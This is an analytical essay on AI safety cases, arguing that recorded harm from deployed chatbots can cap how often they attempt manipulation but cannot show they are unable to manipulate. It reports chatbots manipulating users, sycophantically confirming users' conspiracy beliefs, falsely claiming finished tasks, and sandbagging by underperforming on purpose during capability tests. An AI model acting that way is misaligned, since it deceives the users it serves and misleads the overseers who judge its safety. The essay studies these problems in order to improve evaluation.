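# Why harm seen in deployment limits how often AI models manipulate but not how well they could

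## Manipulation, capability, propensity and safety cases

Chatbots built on large language models now talk with a large part of the world's population. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) put ChatGPT's weekly users alone at 700 million. These chatbots could harm people by manipulating them, which means getting a person to believe or do something by working around that person's judgement. The companies that run chatbots, and some public institutes, watch for such harm in real use. Their observations help show how often models manipulate people. How well a model could manipulate someone is a separate question, and the two are easy to confuse.

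Take an invented company whose chatbot holds ten million conversations a month. In one month its staff find five cases in which the chatbot manipulated a user into something harmful. The company publishes the figure and adds that its chatbot is evidently unable to manipulate people. Its reasoning seems to be this:

1. We recorded almost no harmful manipulation by the chatbot.
2. If the chatbot were able to manipulate people, we would have recorded a good deal of it.
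3. Therefore the chatbot is unable to manipulate people.

The argument is valid, and we can grant premise 1. But premise 2 holds only if an able chatbot would also have tried often, used its full ability, met people it could manipulate, and left traces that the staff would find. Even if the staff catch every case, the company could publish the same figure for two chatbots with very different abilities. A chatbot that attempts manipulation in one conversation per million and succeeds half the time harms five people in ten million conversations. A chatbot that attempts it in one conversation per thousand and succeeds once in two thousand attempts also harms five, although its success rate is a thousand times lower.

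### Persuasion and manipulation

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines persuasion as any influence that aims to change what a person believes or does. Manipulation is persuasion that works by deliberately circumventing or weakening the person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a cognitive bias or misrepresenting the facts. Rational persuasion gives reasons and evidence and leaves the person free to weigh them, so it succeeds only if the evidence survives scrutiny. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google DeepMind's public account of the study, contrasts a model that gives someone the facts to make a good health care decision with a model that uses fear to push them into a bad one.

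This definition includes deception (deliberately causing a false belief) but excludes coercion (forcibly narrowing a person's options) and nudging (rearranging how the options appear). *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues, 2025) uses a broader definition and is concerned with a model that tries to influence staff at the company that built it. It counts bribery, blackmail and even rational argument as manipulation when the model uses them to steer employees towards harm. A chatbot's threat to a user therefore counts as manipulation under that definition but as coercion under Google DeepMind's, so a count of manipulation cases means little unless the definition is given. The narrower definition suits public chatbots, because they routinely give users reasoned advice, which shouldn't be counted as harm.

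The word "deliberately" is hard to apply to a language model. In their experiments, Akbulut and colleagues count manipulative cues in a model's replies, which are easier to observe than intent. They look for eight kinds, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and invented urgency.

They also separate two ways in which manipulation does harm. Process harm occurs even when an attempt at manipulation fails, because the attempt itself doesn't respect the person's ability to deliberate. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt changes what the person believes or does, and the change goes against the person's own interest. Suppose a chatbot invents a deadline to hurry a user into an unsuitable loan. The false deadline is a process harm even if the user ignores it, while outcome harm arises only if the user signs and is worse off for it. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act focuses on outcomes,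 since it bans certain manipulative practices only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Complaints probably also tend to reflect outcome harm, because a user who ignored a false deadline has little reason to complain.

### Capability as success when a model tries

A claim that the chatbot is unable to manipulate is about what would happen if it tried. Philosophers have long analysed human ability in roughly this way, holding that a person can do something if she would do it were she to try. Harding and Sharadin (2024) adapt the idea to AI in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* Roughly, they say a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites this definition in explaining what capability tests are for.

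Their running example is a man named Kevin who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. He makes mistakes in a badly lit room but keeps his skill, so poor performance does not entail a lack of competence. The company's case is more extreme, as if nobody handed Kevin a vase all year. He would detect no forgeries that year, but it would be odd to conclude that he cannot detect them.

Harding and Sharadin say that a language model tries to do something when the best explanation of its output is that the output aims at doing that thing. Trying in this sense involves no will or inner effort. They propose a behavioural test for it, in which the output should change when the input is altered in a way that matters to the task and stay the same when the alteration is irrelevant. For example, suppose a model is asked for 23 + 34 and answers 57. If it is adding, replacing 23 with 24 should change the answer,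 and replacing the plus sign with the word "plus" should not. But if the prompt also tells the model to answer 57 whatever the question, the answer will still be 57 after the switch to 24, which shows that the model was not adding, even though its first answer was correct.

The test might be applied to a chatbot that tells a hesitant user a food supplement is about to sell out. An evaluator changes the stock figures that the chatbot can see, then replaces the hesitant user with one who has already decided to buy. If the warning changes with the stock figures, the chatbot was passing on information, but if it depends on the user's hesitation whatever the stock, pressure is the better explanation. Harding and Sharadin admit that the test is coarse. For some tasks every change to the input is relevant, and behaviour alone never fully settles which explanation is best. Persuasion may well be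 such a task, since a change in the user's tone can alter what would persuade them. Harding and Sharadin suggest that in these cases evaluators may have to look at the computation inside the model.

Under Harding and Sharadin's full definition, a model has a capability if there is some set of background conditions, such as a way of prompting it, under which it reliably succeeds when it tries. An evaluator who follows their procedure varies the conditions, discards every output that was not an attempt, and measures success among the rest. This would discard nearly all of the company's ten million conversations. Harding and Sharadin warn against claims about ability when a model tries on only a very narrow range of queries. The company also observed its chatbot only in ordinary use. To find favourable conditions, evaluators use elicitation, which means prompting, training or equipping a model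 so that a test brings out its full ability.

This account also explains why a clean record is such weak evidence that a safety-trained chatbot is unable to manipulate people. Developers commonly train chatbots on human ratings of their answers, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. Harding and Sharadin argue that this training makes a model far less likely to try things that people judge harmful but, for most capabilities, does not change how well it succeeds when it does try. They point out that the training changes the model's parameters relatively little, that a modest amount of further training easily undoes it, and that suitable prompts get round it. A company that has trained its chatbot well should therefore expect few recorded cases of manipulation, however capable of it the chatbot is.

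Harding and Sharadin raise a difficult case for their own account. Suppose a model has been trained so effectively that no prompt could get it to attempt a given task. It seems natural to say that the model has lost the ability, yet it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. They therefore borrow a condition from the philosophy of action: a model is able to do something only if it could bring it about by trying some action that is practically available to it. For a language model, availability depends on how probable the relevant outputs are. The imagined model makes no attempt even when skilled people do their utmost to provoke one. The company can't conclude that its chatbot is similarly unable to manipulate just because it never tries in deployment, since customers who ask about recipes and tax forms have not put it to that test.

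### Propensity and the range of situations

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, use "propensities" to mean a model's systematic tendencies to produce particular behaviours. More capability can only help on a task, but a propensity can be too strong or too weak for it. They therefore model success as a hill-shaped curve, high within a certain band of propensity and lower on either side. In one of their examples, which resembles the company's mistake, a system with high communication skills and a low tendency to manipulate is less likely to succeed at persuasion tasks. They attribute the failure to its propensity rather than a lack of capability.

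A propensity figure should be reported with the range of situations it covers. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues object to single propensity scores partly because the score shifts with the mix of situations in the test. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) describes how evaluators can produce such shifts deliberately. They use system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation, to push the model up and down a scale from −3 to +3. Akbulut and colleagues likewise measure manipulative cues under two sets of instructions. Both give the model a hidden goal, but only one tells it to use manipulative cues. Neither resembles an ordinary request, such as a customer's question about a tax form. King cautions that behaviour in their controlled setting does not necessarily predict behaviour in the world. The same caution applies to inferring laboratory behaviour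 from behaviour in the world.

Four quantities help to keep all this apart:

- The attempt rate, *a*, is the share of conversations in which the model tries to manipulate the user towards a harmful end. It expresses propensity in a given range of situations.
- The success rate, *s*, is the share of those attempts that work, at the effort the model actually makes and on the people it actually meets.
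- The full-effort success rate, *k*, is the success rate the model would reach if it used its whole ability. A claim of inability is a claim about *k*.
- The recording rate, *d*, is the share of successful manipulations that someone notices, attributes to the model and records.

The rate of recorded harm is the product of *a*, *s* and *d*, and *k* does not appear in it. The gap between *s* and *k* matters because a model can attempt manipulation without doing it as well as it could. Harding and Sharadin observe that some prompting methods mainly get a model to attempt a task, while others, such as asking it to reason step by step, raise its chance of success once it tries. A chatbot that casually tries to frighten a user in one reply has attempted manipulation, but that reply is a poor measure of what it could do with a plan, a file on the user and a month of conversation.

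### What a safety case has to show

A company that wants a regulator to rely on its claim may put the claim into a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The practice comes from safety-critical industries. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) applies it to catastrophes that advanced AI might cause. The developer must show that the probability of catastrophe over a set period stays below a threshold such as 0.1%, and the paper sorts the possible arguments into four types.

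In an inability argument, the developer claims that the system could not cause the harm in any realistic setting, even with every restriction removed. In a control argument, the developer accepts that the system might be dangerous if left alone and relies on restrictions to prevent the harm. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer claims that the system could cause the harm but would not. In a deference argument, the developer relies on a credible AI adviser's judgment that the system is safe. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to use these arguments in that order as systems grow more powerful. Dassanayake and colleagues apply the first three to manipulation.

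Each type needs its own evidence. To argue inability, the developer needs a ceiling on capability, which here means good grounds for thinking that *k* is low even under the most favourable conditions anyone could realistically arrange. Clymer and colleagues point out that this is harder than showing that a model has a dangerous capability, which takes only a demonstration. The developer must rule out ability that the tests failed to bring out, whether because the prompts were poor or because the model was sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). Their preferred check, which is not part of monitoring how customers use a chatbot, is to train the model on human demonstrations of the task and see whether it still fails.

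Proper tests of manipulation are hard to run. Harding and Sharadin argue that some capabilities may never have a good benchmark, because it would be dangerous or unethical to train a model that might have them. Their example is the ability to convince people with depression to harm themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also mentions ethical obstacles to testing manipulation in realistic settings. It is understandable that a company short of such tests would use the records it already has.

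Those records fit better into a trustworthiness argument, which needs a ceiling on propensity. The developer must show that *a* stays low across the situations the system will meet, however high *k* is. Low recorded harm is relevant evidence for this, although the record also depends on *s* and *d*. The main worry is distribution shift, a systematic difference between the situations in which someone checked the system and those in which it later operates. Clymer and colleagues give the example of users who together put more effort into breaking a model's safeguards than its evaluators did.

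The company might reply that its claim covered only the chatbot as deployed, including its filters. Harding and Sharadin's account allows that reading, since a model behind a perfect content filter keeps its general ability but lacks the ability in that deployment. In Clymer and colleagues' scheme, however, this is a control argument, and it needs evidence that the filter would stop a model and a user who were doing their best to get past it.

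### Field harm evidence

The company has only field harm evidence, meaning evidence of harm from models in real use. Usage studies take large samples of real conversations and classify what people ask for and how the model replies. Incident reports describe single events in which a system harmed someone or nearly did, and public databases collect many of them. Complaints come from users or their families and go to the company, a regulator or a consumer body. Lawsuits allege that a chatbot contributed to a particular injury, and they can make whole conversation logs public. Misuse reports, usually from the company itself, describe customers who used its models against other people, for example to run scams or spread propaganda.

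## What a recorded harm rate can and cannot bound

A company can turn field harm evidence into a rate by counting the recorded cases of harmful manipulation and dividing by the number of conversations. Call the long-run value of this rate *r*. If every recorded case really is the success of an attempt, *r* is the product of the attempt rate, the success rate and the recording rate:

*r* = *a* × *s* × *d*.

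The equation holds even if the three factors are related, because *s* is a share of attempts and *d* is a share of successes. But *d* must then be averaged over successes, not over attempts. Suppose half of a chatbot's attempts are crude and half are skilled. The crude ones work 2% of the time, and staff record half of those successes. The skilled ones work 40% of the time, but staff record only 1% of those successes, because a well-deceived user seldom complains. Then *s* is 21%, and *d* is about 3%, because nearly all the successes come from skilled attempts. Someone who gave the two recording rates equal weight would put *d* at about 25% and expect nearly eight times too many recorded cases.

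### The floor under capability

None of the three factors can exceed 1, so their product, *r*, can't exceed *s*. A model that used its whole ability on the same people would do at least as well as it actually did, so *k* is at least *s*. The recorded harm rate *r* is therefore a lower bound on the capability *k*.

This floor is very low on its own. If *r* is one in a million, we know only that the model's success rate is at least one in a million. But the floor rises if we also know that attempts are rare. Rearranging the equation gives *s* = *r* / (*a* × *d*), and since *d* is at most 1, *s* is at least *r* / *a*. If *r* is one in a million and *a* is at most one in 100,000, a million conversations contain about one recorded success and at most about ten attempts, so at least 10% of attempts work.

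The company in the earlier example recorded five cases in ten million conversations. If its chatbot almost never tries to manipulate anyone, and *a* is at most one in a million, then the chatbot made at most about ten attempts, and five recorded successes put *s* at 50% or more. Luck may have inflated the count, since a chatbot that averaged two recorded cases per ten million conversations would still produce five or more about one time in twenty. Allowing for that, *s* would still be at least about 20%, too high to call the chatbot unable to manipulate people.

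The lower bound on the success rate is only as reliable as the upper limit on attempts. Manski and Molinari (2020) discuss a similar difficulty with Covid-19 deaths in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*. In Italy, 12.5% of people with confirmed infections had died by 6 April 2020. But testing had missed many infections, and Manski and Molinari calculated that at most 8.6% of all infected people had died. Similarly, someone who counts every successful manipulation but only ten of a hundred attempts will overstate the success rate tenfold.

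### No recorded cases, and the rule of three

A record with no cases puts an upper limit on the true recorded rate, *r*, but no lower limit above zero. The staff of a second invented company, for example, have recorded no case of harmful manipulation in 1,000,000 conversations. The chance that a single conversation adds no case is 1 − *r*, so the chance that *n* conversations in a row add none is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. For small *r* this is close to e^(−*nr*), which falls to 5% when *nr* is about 3. So after *n* observations without an event, the upper 95% confidence limit on the event's rate is about 3/*n*, a result known as the "rule of three". For this company, the limit is about 3 cases per million conversations.

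Doctors have used the rule for decades. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons who have treated more than about 30 patients without seeing a particular complication. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that the "95%" means that if the true rate were above the limit, a clean record would turn up at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of lying below the limit, because that probability also depends on how plausible the various rates were beforehand.

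The rule of three limits only the rate of *recorded* harm, so its value depends on how completely harm is recorded. *Missing data as data* gives the example of a survey about burglary. If 99% of a city's residents answer and none report a burglary, burglary is probably rare there, but if only 10% answer, the absence of reports is much weaker evidence. For the same reason, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers who read that a drug caused no harm to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for it. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators' guidance endorses the rule of three for side effects that never appeared in trials, but advises against estimating how common a side effect is from the reports that doctors and patients happen to send in.

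For the chatbot, *d* is the share of harm that gets recorded. Suppose the company has good evidence that *d* is at least 0.1, perhaps because it followed up a random sample of users. Then the rate of successful manipulation, *a* × *s*, is at most the recorded rate of 3 in a million divided by 0.1, or 30 in a million. The company can calculate this limit without knowing how often the chatbot tries to manipulate users or how good it is at it.

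### The ceiling on propensity

To limit *a* separately, the company needs to know something about *s*. Rearranging the equation gives *a* = *r* / (*s* × *d*), which is largest when *r* is as high as it could be and *s* and *d* are as low as they could be:

*a* ≤ (upper limit of *r*) / (minimum of *s* × minimum of *d*).

Suppose experiments have established that *s* is at least 0.2. With *d* at least 0.1 as before, *a* is at most 0.000003 / 0.02 = 0.00015, or 150 attempts in a million conversations. To check this, suppose there are 150 attempts. On average, at least 30 would succeed and staff would record at least three of those. If a chatbot averages three recorded cases per million conversations, the chance of recording none in a million is only 5%.

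Without a minimum for *s*, the share of manipulation attempts that succeed, a recorded harm rate puts no upper limit on how often a model attempts manipulation. A chatbot that tried to manipulate every user and failed every time would produce no recorded harm. The record can't supply a minimum for *s* because it omits failed attempts. Estimating one requires experiments in which a model does attempt manipulation and researchers check on every participant, including those who noticed nothing. Field data alone therefore limits neither propensity nor capability, and it limits propensity only when combined with experimental evidence that attempts tend to work.

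The experiments also have to resemble deployment, since *s* is the success rate of attempts made there. A model instructed to manipulate people in an experiment may well succeed more often than a deployed chatbot making casual attempts (a later section covers the measured rates). If the experiment gives 20% but casual attempts work only 1% of the time, the true ceiling on *a* is 0.003, twenty times the one we calculated. The company could narrow its claim and say that 0.00015 limits only the rate of attempts at least as effective as those in the experiment. That seems sensible, since ineffective attempts do less harm, but it leaves open how often the chatbot makes less effective ones.

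*d* poses a similar difficulty. If staff estimate it from clumsy attempts, which users tend to notice, they will set the minimum too high for skilled ones. The company needs values of *s* and *d* that hold for the same attempts, so it can't safely take each from whichever study is most convenient.

### Why capability gets no ceiling

We can turn the equation round in the same way to look for an upper limit on *s*:

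*s* ≤ (upper limit of *r*) / (minimum of *a* × minimum of *d*).

This time the company needs a minimum for *a*, how often its chatbot tries to manipulate. If it knew that *a* was at least 0.001 and *d* at least 0.1, a clean record over a million conversations would limit *s* to 3%. To get from *s* to *k*, it would also need a minimum for effort, the fraction of its full-effort success rate that the model achieves in practice. If that fraction were at least a half, *k* would be at most 6%. A deployment record could therefore support a claim of inability in principle, but nobody has these minimums.

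Suppose instead that *a* might be as low as 0.00000001, or one conversation in a hundred million. The formula then gives an upper limit of 3,000 for *s*, which tells us nothing because a success rate can't exceed 1 anyway. The expected number of attempts in a million such conversations is 0.01, so the chatbot almost certainly never tried. With *d* at 0.1, the limit falls below 1 only if *a* is known to be above 0.00003.

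A company's recorded cases can't show that attempts are common enough to give a useful limit on *s*. Each case proves an attempt, so *a* is at least *r*. But if we replace *a* with *r* in the formula, and *d* is at most 1, we can't get a limit on *s* below 1. The cases are consistent with a chatbot that tried only on those occasions and succeeded every time.

A minimum for effort is even harder to establish. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test in which GPT-4 Turbo had to exploit a common kind of software flaw. It succeeded in 5% of cases. When another team gave the same model better supporting software, it succeeded in 71% at the first attempt and in all of them with several attempts. The original test had therefore drawn out far less than half of the model's ability. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that current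 evaluation methods can set lower limits on capability but never upper ones. Clymer and colleagues are more hopeful, at least where evaluators can train a model on human demonstrations, but a deployment record involves no such training.

The size of a deployment record doesn't help to bound *k*, because *k* concerns the best the model could do. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) distinguishes a system's average performance from the best it can achieve, and observes that only the average calls for large samples. Ten million conversations can give a precise estimate of that average.

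### The same numbers in Bayesian form

A clean record may be some evidence that a chatbot cannot manipulate people, even if it does not prove it. By Bayes' theorem, the strength of that evidence depends on how probable the clean record would be if the chatbot could manipulate people, compared with how probable it would be if it could not.

This example again uses a million conversations, with *d* now exactly 0.1. The capable chatbot has an *s* of 0.2 and the incapable one has an *s* of 0. The incapable chatbot will certainly leave a clean record. The capable one produces 1,000,000 × *a* × 0.2 × 0.1 recorded cases on average, and its chance of leaving a clean record is e raised to minus that average. The last column below assumes we initially thought the two equally likely.

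| Attempt rate *a* | Average recorded cases if capable | Chance of a clean record if capable | Probability that it is capable, given a clean record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00000001 | 0.0002 | 0.9998 | 50.0% |
| 0.000001 | 0.02 | 0.980 | 49.5% |
| 0.0001 | 2 | 0.135 | 11.9% |
| 0.001 | 20 | 0.000000002 | practically 0 |

At the lowest attempt rate, both chatbots would almost certainly leave a clean record, so we can't use the record to tell which one we have. At a rate of 0.0001 the record is some evidence, and at 0.001 it is nearly conclusive. The objection is therefore right about chatbots that we know attempt manipulation fairly often. Even for those chatbots, the record is evidence only about *s*, because a chatbot that tries often but with little effort could have an *s* near 0 and a high *k*.

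In practice we don't know *a*, so our estimate of the chatbot's ability depends heavily on what we assume about *a*. Even two assumptions that both seem neutral can give very different results. If we treat every value of *a* between 0 and 1 as equally likely, we imply that *a* is probably very large, and the clean record cuts the probability that the chatbot is capable from 50% to about 0.005%. If we instead treat every order of magnitude between 0.00000001 and 1 as equally likely, the same record leaves that probability at about 30%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that when an event has never occurred, different supposedly uninformative starting assumptions can lead to conflicting advice. It recommends using whatever real information one has. For a safety-trained chatbot, that information is that attempts are probably very rare, and the rarer they are,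 the less we can learn from its clean record about what it could do.

Engineers who assess self-driving cars have a more cautious method, called conservative Bayesian inference. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* describes an assessor who writes down only the beliefs that the evidence supports. Of all the starting probabilities that fit those beliefs, the assessor adopts the set that gives the least confidence in the system's reliability. Suppose that our company can justify only a 50% chance that its chatbot is capable of manipulation, and has no evidence about how often a capable chatbot would try it. The least favourable assumption is that a capable chatbot would practically never try, so the probability that ours is capable stays at 50% however long its record stays clean.

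### Why more of the same data doesn't help

Even a much longer record can leave the question unsettled. Suppose *a* is equally likely to be 0.00000001 or 0.0001, whether or not the chatbot is capable. After a million clean conversations, the probability that it is capable falls from 50% to 36%. After a hundred million, it is 33%. The extra 99 million conversations mostly help rule out a capable chatbot that tries often, and do very little to rule out one that hardly ever tries.

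*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) separates statistical imprecision, which shrinks as a sample grows, from identification problems, which remain however large the sample. When there is an identification problem, the quantity of interest may still be *partially identified*, meaning that the data and some credible assumptions confine it to a range narrower than what is logically possible but wider than a single value. Our company has an identification problem. It could learn only the product of *a*, *s* and *d*, even from an endless record, and many combinations of values have the same product.

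His analysis of medical treatment applies closely to the chatbot. Suppose only some patients took a drug, and we want to know what the recovery rate would have been if everybody had taken it. We know the recovery rate among those who took it, but the rate among the others, had they taken it, could be anything from 0 to 100%. So the range of possible rates for the whole population is as wide as the share who did not take the drug. For the chatbot, attempting manipulation corresponds to taking the drug. Even if we knew that it tries in one conversation in 10,000 and succeeds in 20% of those, its success rate if it had tried in every conversation could be anywhere from 0.002% to 99.992%.

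Researchers can often narrow such a range by adding an assumption. In early April 2020, officials had tested only about 0.5% of people in Illinois, 1.7% in New York and 1.2% in Italy for Covid-19. Manski and Molinari found that, with no assumption about everyone else, the range for the infection rate was more than 98 percentage points wide in all three places. They then assumed that infection was no more common among untested people than among tested ones, which was reasonable because officials mostly reserved tests for people with symptoms or a known contact. Together with limits on how often a negative result was wrong, this assumption narrowed the range for Illinois to between 0.1% and 51.7%. Stoye (2020), in *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*, also got informative ranges by setting limits on the tests' accuracy and on how far officials had targeted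 them at infected people. The company's experimental minimum for *s* similarly narrows the range for propensity.

Bounding capability would require a corresponding assumption, that the chatbot would be no more successful in the conversations where it didn't try to manipulate the user than in those where it did. This would be plausible for a human swindler, who picks easy victims. But a safety-trained chatbot's few attempts may be more like accidents, in which case there is no reason to assume they involved the users who were easiest to manipulate. The company would also need to know *s*, which its record doesn't give.

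Pooling the records of several products doesn't lower the upper end of the range either. Manski describes how ranges from different groups can be combined by keeping only their overlap, if the true value is the same in each group. In his example, ranges of 0.4 to 0.7, 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.5 to 1 for patients' survival overlap only from 0.5 to 0.6. If three products built on the same model give ranges for *s* of 0.02 to 1, 0.1 to 1 and 0.3 to 1, the overlap is 0.3 to 1. Further products might raise the lower end, but the upper end stays at 1 as long as every range reaches 1.

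The company could assume that its chatbot tries to manipulate users in at least one conversation in a thousand. But under Manski's "law of decreasing credibility", stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible, and this one would be especially hard to justify for a company that has trained its chatbot not to manipulate.

### What the limits assume

The rule of three assumes that conversations are independent, so the outcome of one has no bearing on the next. Real conversations come in clusters because the same people keep coming back. Suppose the million conversations came from 10,000 users who held 100 each and, in the extreme case, all of a user's conversations turned out alike. The company would then have only 10,000 independent observations. The upper limit on *r* would rise from 3 in a million to 3 in 10,000, and the ceiling on *a* from 0.00015 to 0.015. Engineers face the same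 problem when they test software repeatedly. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) allow for it by adding a second unknown to their model, the probability that a run fails when the one before it failed.

The limits also assume *stable behaviour*. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) states this assumption for a self-driving car's safety monitor, which it assesses on decisions drawn from a fixed and stable mix of driving situations. Companies update chatbots often, and the mix of users changes too. If only the last 100,000 of our million conversations involved the current version, the ceiling on *a* for that version is 0.0015, ten times the original figure. An old floor under capability is somewhat more reliable, because a modest update may leave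 the model's skills unchanged, but it too describes the version that produced the cases.

*Correct attribution* matters mainly to the floor. *The First Positive* gives a medical example in which one person in 250,000 has the condition being tested for. If the test gives one false alarm in 13,000, only 4.9% of positive results are genuine. Harmful manipulation may be about as rare as that condition. If reviewers wrongly labeled one harmless conversation in a million as manipulation, they would produce about ten false cases in ten million conversations. The first company recorded only five cases in total, so those cases could no longer support a floor. The ceiling on propensity would still hold, because false cases only raise *r* and make the ceiling looser than it need be. If reviewers overlook real cases, *d* falls, and the ceiling holds as long as the company's minimum for *d* allows for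 this.

Even a careful reviewer may be unable to tell whether an attempt worked. Salako and Muhammad point out that if a car brakes and nothing happens, this doesn't show that it needed to brake. One has to reconstruct what would have happened if it hadn't. Likewise, if a chatbot frightens a user and she sells her shares, she may have been about to sell them anyway. An experiment can measure how often this happens by comparing people who met the manipulation with people who did not, but a complaint comes with no such comparison. Salako and Muhammad also found that records which note a failure but not its type can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use them conservatively.

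Lastly, the equation leaves out *harm without any attempt*. Suppose a shop's stock figures are out of date, and its chatbot wrongly tells a user that only two of an item are left. The user hurries to buy, regrets it, and complains of false urgency. The urgency was false, but the chatbot was only passing on information. Such cases add to the recorded rate regardless of *a* and *s*, so the company has to subtract them before it calculates a floor. If two of the first company's five cases were of this kind, the floor we first calculated would fall from 50% to 30%, and if all five were, there would be no floor.

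## What deployment records show and what they miss

Real deployment records are messier than those of our invented companies. They are also hard to get, because chatbot conversations are private and usually only the company that runs the chatbot can study them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined one of the largest samples so far, 1,499,397 conversations that consumers held with Anthropic's chatbot Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025.

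### What 1.5 million conversations contained

Sharma and colleagues looked for something broader than manipulation. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments aren't her own, or her actions go against her values. A transcript seldom shows what someone truly values, so they mainly measured the potential for these outcomes. A conversation has reality distortion potential if the chatbot's replies could give the user a false picture of the world. It has value judgment distortion potential if she leaves moral judgments to the chatbot. It has action distortion potential if she leaves important personal decisions or actions to the chatbot, for instance by having it write a break-up message that she sends unchanged.

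Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, first discarded conversations with little bearing on the subject, such as purely technical work, and conversations where the user had malicious aims. That left 110,233 conversations, about 7% of the sample. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each kind of potential in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. For example, leaving a mistaken statistic uncorrected counts as mild reality distortion potential, while confirming a delusion about a government plot counts as severe.

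When Opus found moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, it also checked for signs that the harm had happened, which Sharma and colleagues call *actualized* disempowerment. For example, a user might write that she regrets sending a message the chatbot drafted, or that she ended a relationship because of a conspiracy theory the chatbot confirmed.

| Finding | Share of conversations | Approximate number in the sample |
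|---|---|---|
| Severe reality distortion potential | 0.076% | 1,140 |
| Actualized reality distortion | 0.048% | 720 |
| Actualized action distortion | 0.018% | 270 |
| Actualized value judgment distortion | none found | 0 |

These rates are low, but Sharma and colleagues point out that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential. The rates also vary widely by subject. Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about society and culture, about 5% of those about health, and below 1% of those about software development. Software made up about 40% of all conversations, so Claude's overall rate depends heavily on how many of its users are programmers.

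To check the ratings, a person labeled 50 conversations on seven scales, three for the kinds of potential and four for risk factors such as the user's vulnerability. Opus gave the same rating in 74% of cases and came within one level in 96%. The 96% is weak evidence for the 0.076% figure, which depends on telling "moderate" from "severe", because a model that confused the two would still come within one level. Sharma and colleagues also tested the first filter on 5,000 conversations and found that it removed 11.7% of those that Opus would have rated moderate or severe for some kind of potential. If it missed cases at the same rate in the main sample, the true rates would be about 13% higher.

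They could check the ratings of actualized harm much less thoroughly, because they had only a handful of clear examples. They argue that a classifier prone to false alarms would have flagged many spurious cases while they searched for real ones. This argument is reasonable, but it doesn't provide an error rate.

Users tended to approve of the conversations that worried the researchers. In a separate set of more than 500,000 interactions that users rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down, those with moderate or severe potential of any kind received a larger share of thumbs-up than average, as did those with actualized reality distortion. Interactions with actualized action distortion received a share well below average, probably because Opus often recognized them by the user's regret.

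### Agreement with what users already believed

It may well be true that Claude rarely tries to manipulate anyone, but this is an inference from the low rates, since Sharma and colleagues didn't measure attempts. None of their scales measured whether the chatbot was steering the user towards some end.

The researchers most often traced reality distortion potential to sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The next most common cause was false precision, in which Claude gave specific answers to questions it had no way of answering. Outright invention was rare. Typically, a user asked Claude to confirm a belief, received confirmation, built a larger belief on it and came back for more confirmation. In one group of conversations, users who suspected that someone was persecuting them asked Claude whether they were crazy, and Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences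 as proof of a conspiracy.

Harding and Sharadin test whether a model is trying to do something by checking how its output changes when its input changes, which helps to separate sycophancy from manipulation. Suppose two users have the same evidence about their neighbors, but one thinks her neighbor is spying on her and the other thinks his is harmless. A chatbot that was trying to make people suspicious would push both users towards suspicion, whereas a sycophantic chatbot would agree with both. Sharma and colleagues only observed conversations, so they couldn't vary the user's opinion, but the pattern they describe looks much more like sycophancy.

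Sycophancy could also be counted as manipulation, since it appeals to a person's wish to be right rather than to her reasons, and it can leave her worse off. If so, attempts at manipulation are fairly common, at least in some kinds of conversation. Anthropic sampled a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026 and picked out those in which people wanted personal guidance. Willison (2026) quotes the company's finding that 9% of these included sycophancy, rising to 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality.

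Yet we wouldn't learn much more about ability by counting sycophancy, because it is easy to persuade someone of what she already half believes. A chatbot that does this a thousand times might still be unable to make her suspicious of something she had never doubted, or to talk her out of her savings. But if it does neither in deployment, that isn't evidence that it couldn't, since it was only agreeing with her.

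### No direct estimate of attempts

No one appears to have published an estimate of how often deployed chatbots try to manipulate their users. OpenAI has come closest to being able to produce one. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Another model graded the final reply in each conversation for particular kinds of misbehavior.

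*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) lists 19 kinds of misalignment that OpenAI tracks. Eleven concern forbidden or sensitive content, such as violence, self-harm and emotional reliance on the chatbot. The other eight include fabricated facts, concealed uncertainty, and false claims to have finished a task. None of the 19 is manipulation of the user. A chatbot that falsely claims to have finished a task deceives its user, but the category doesn't show whether it was trying to manipulate her.

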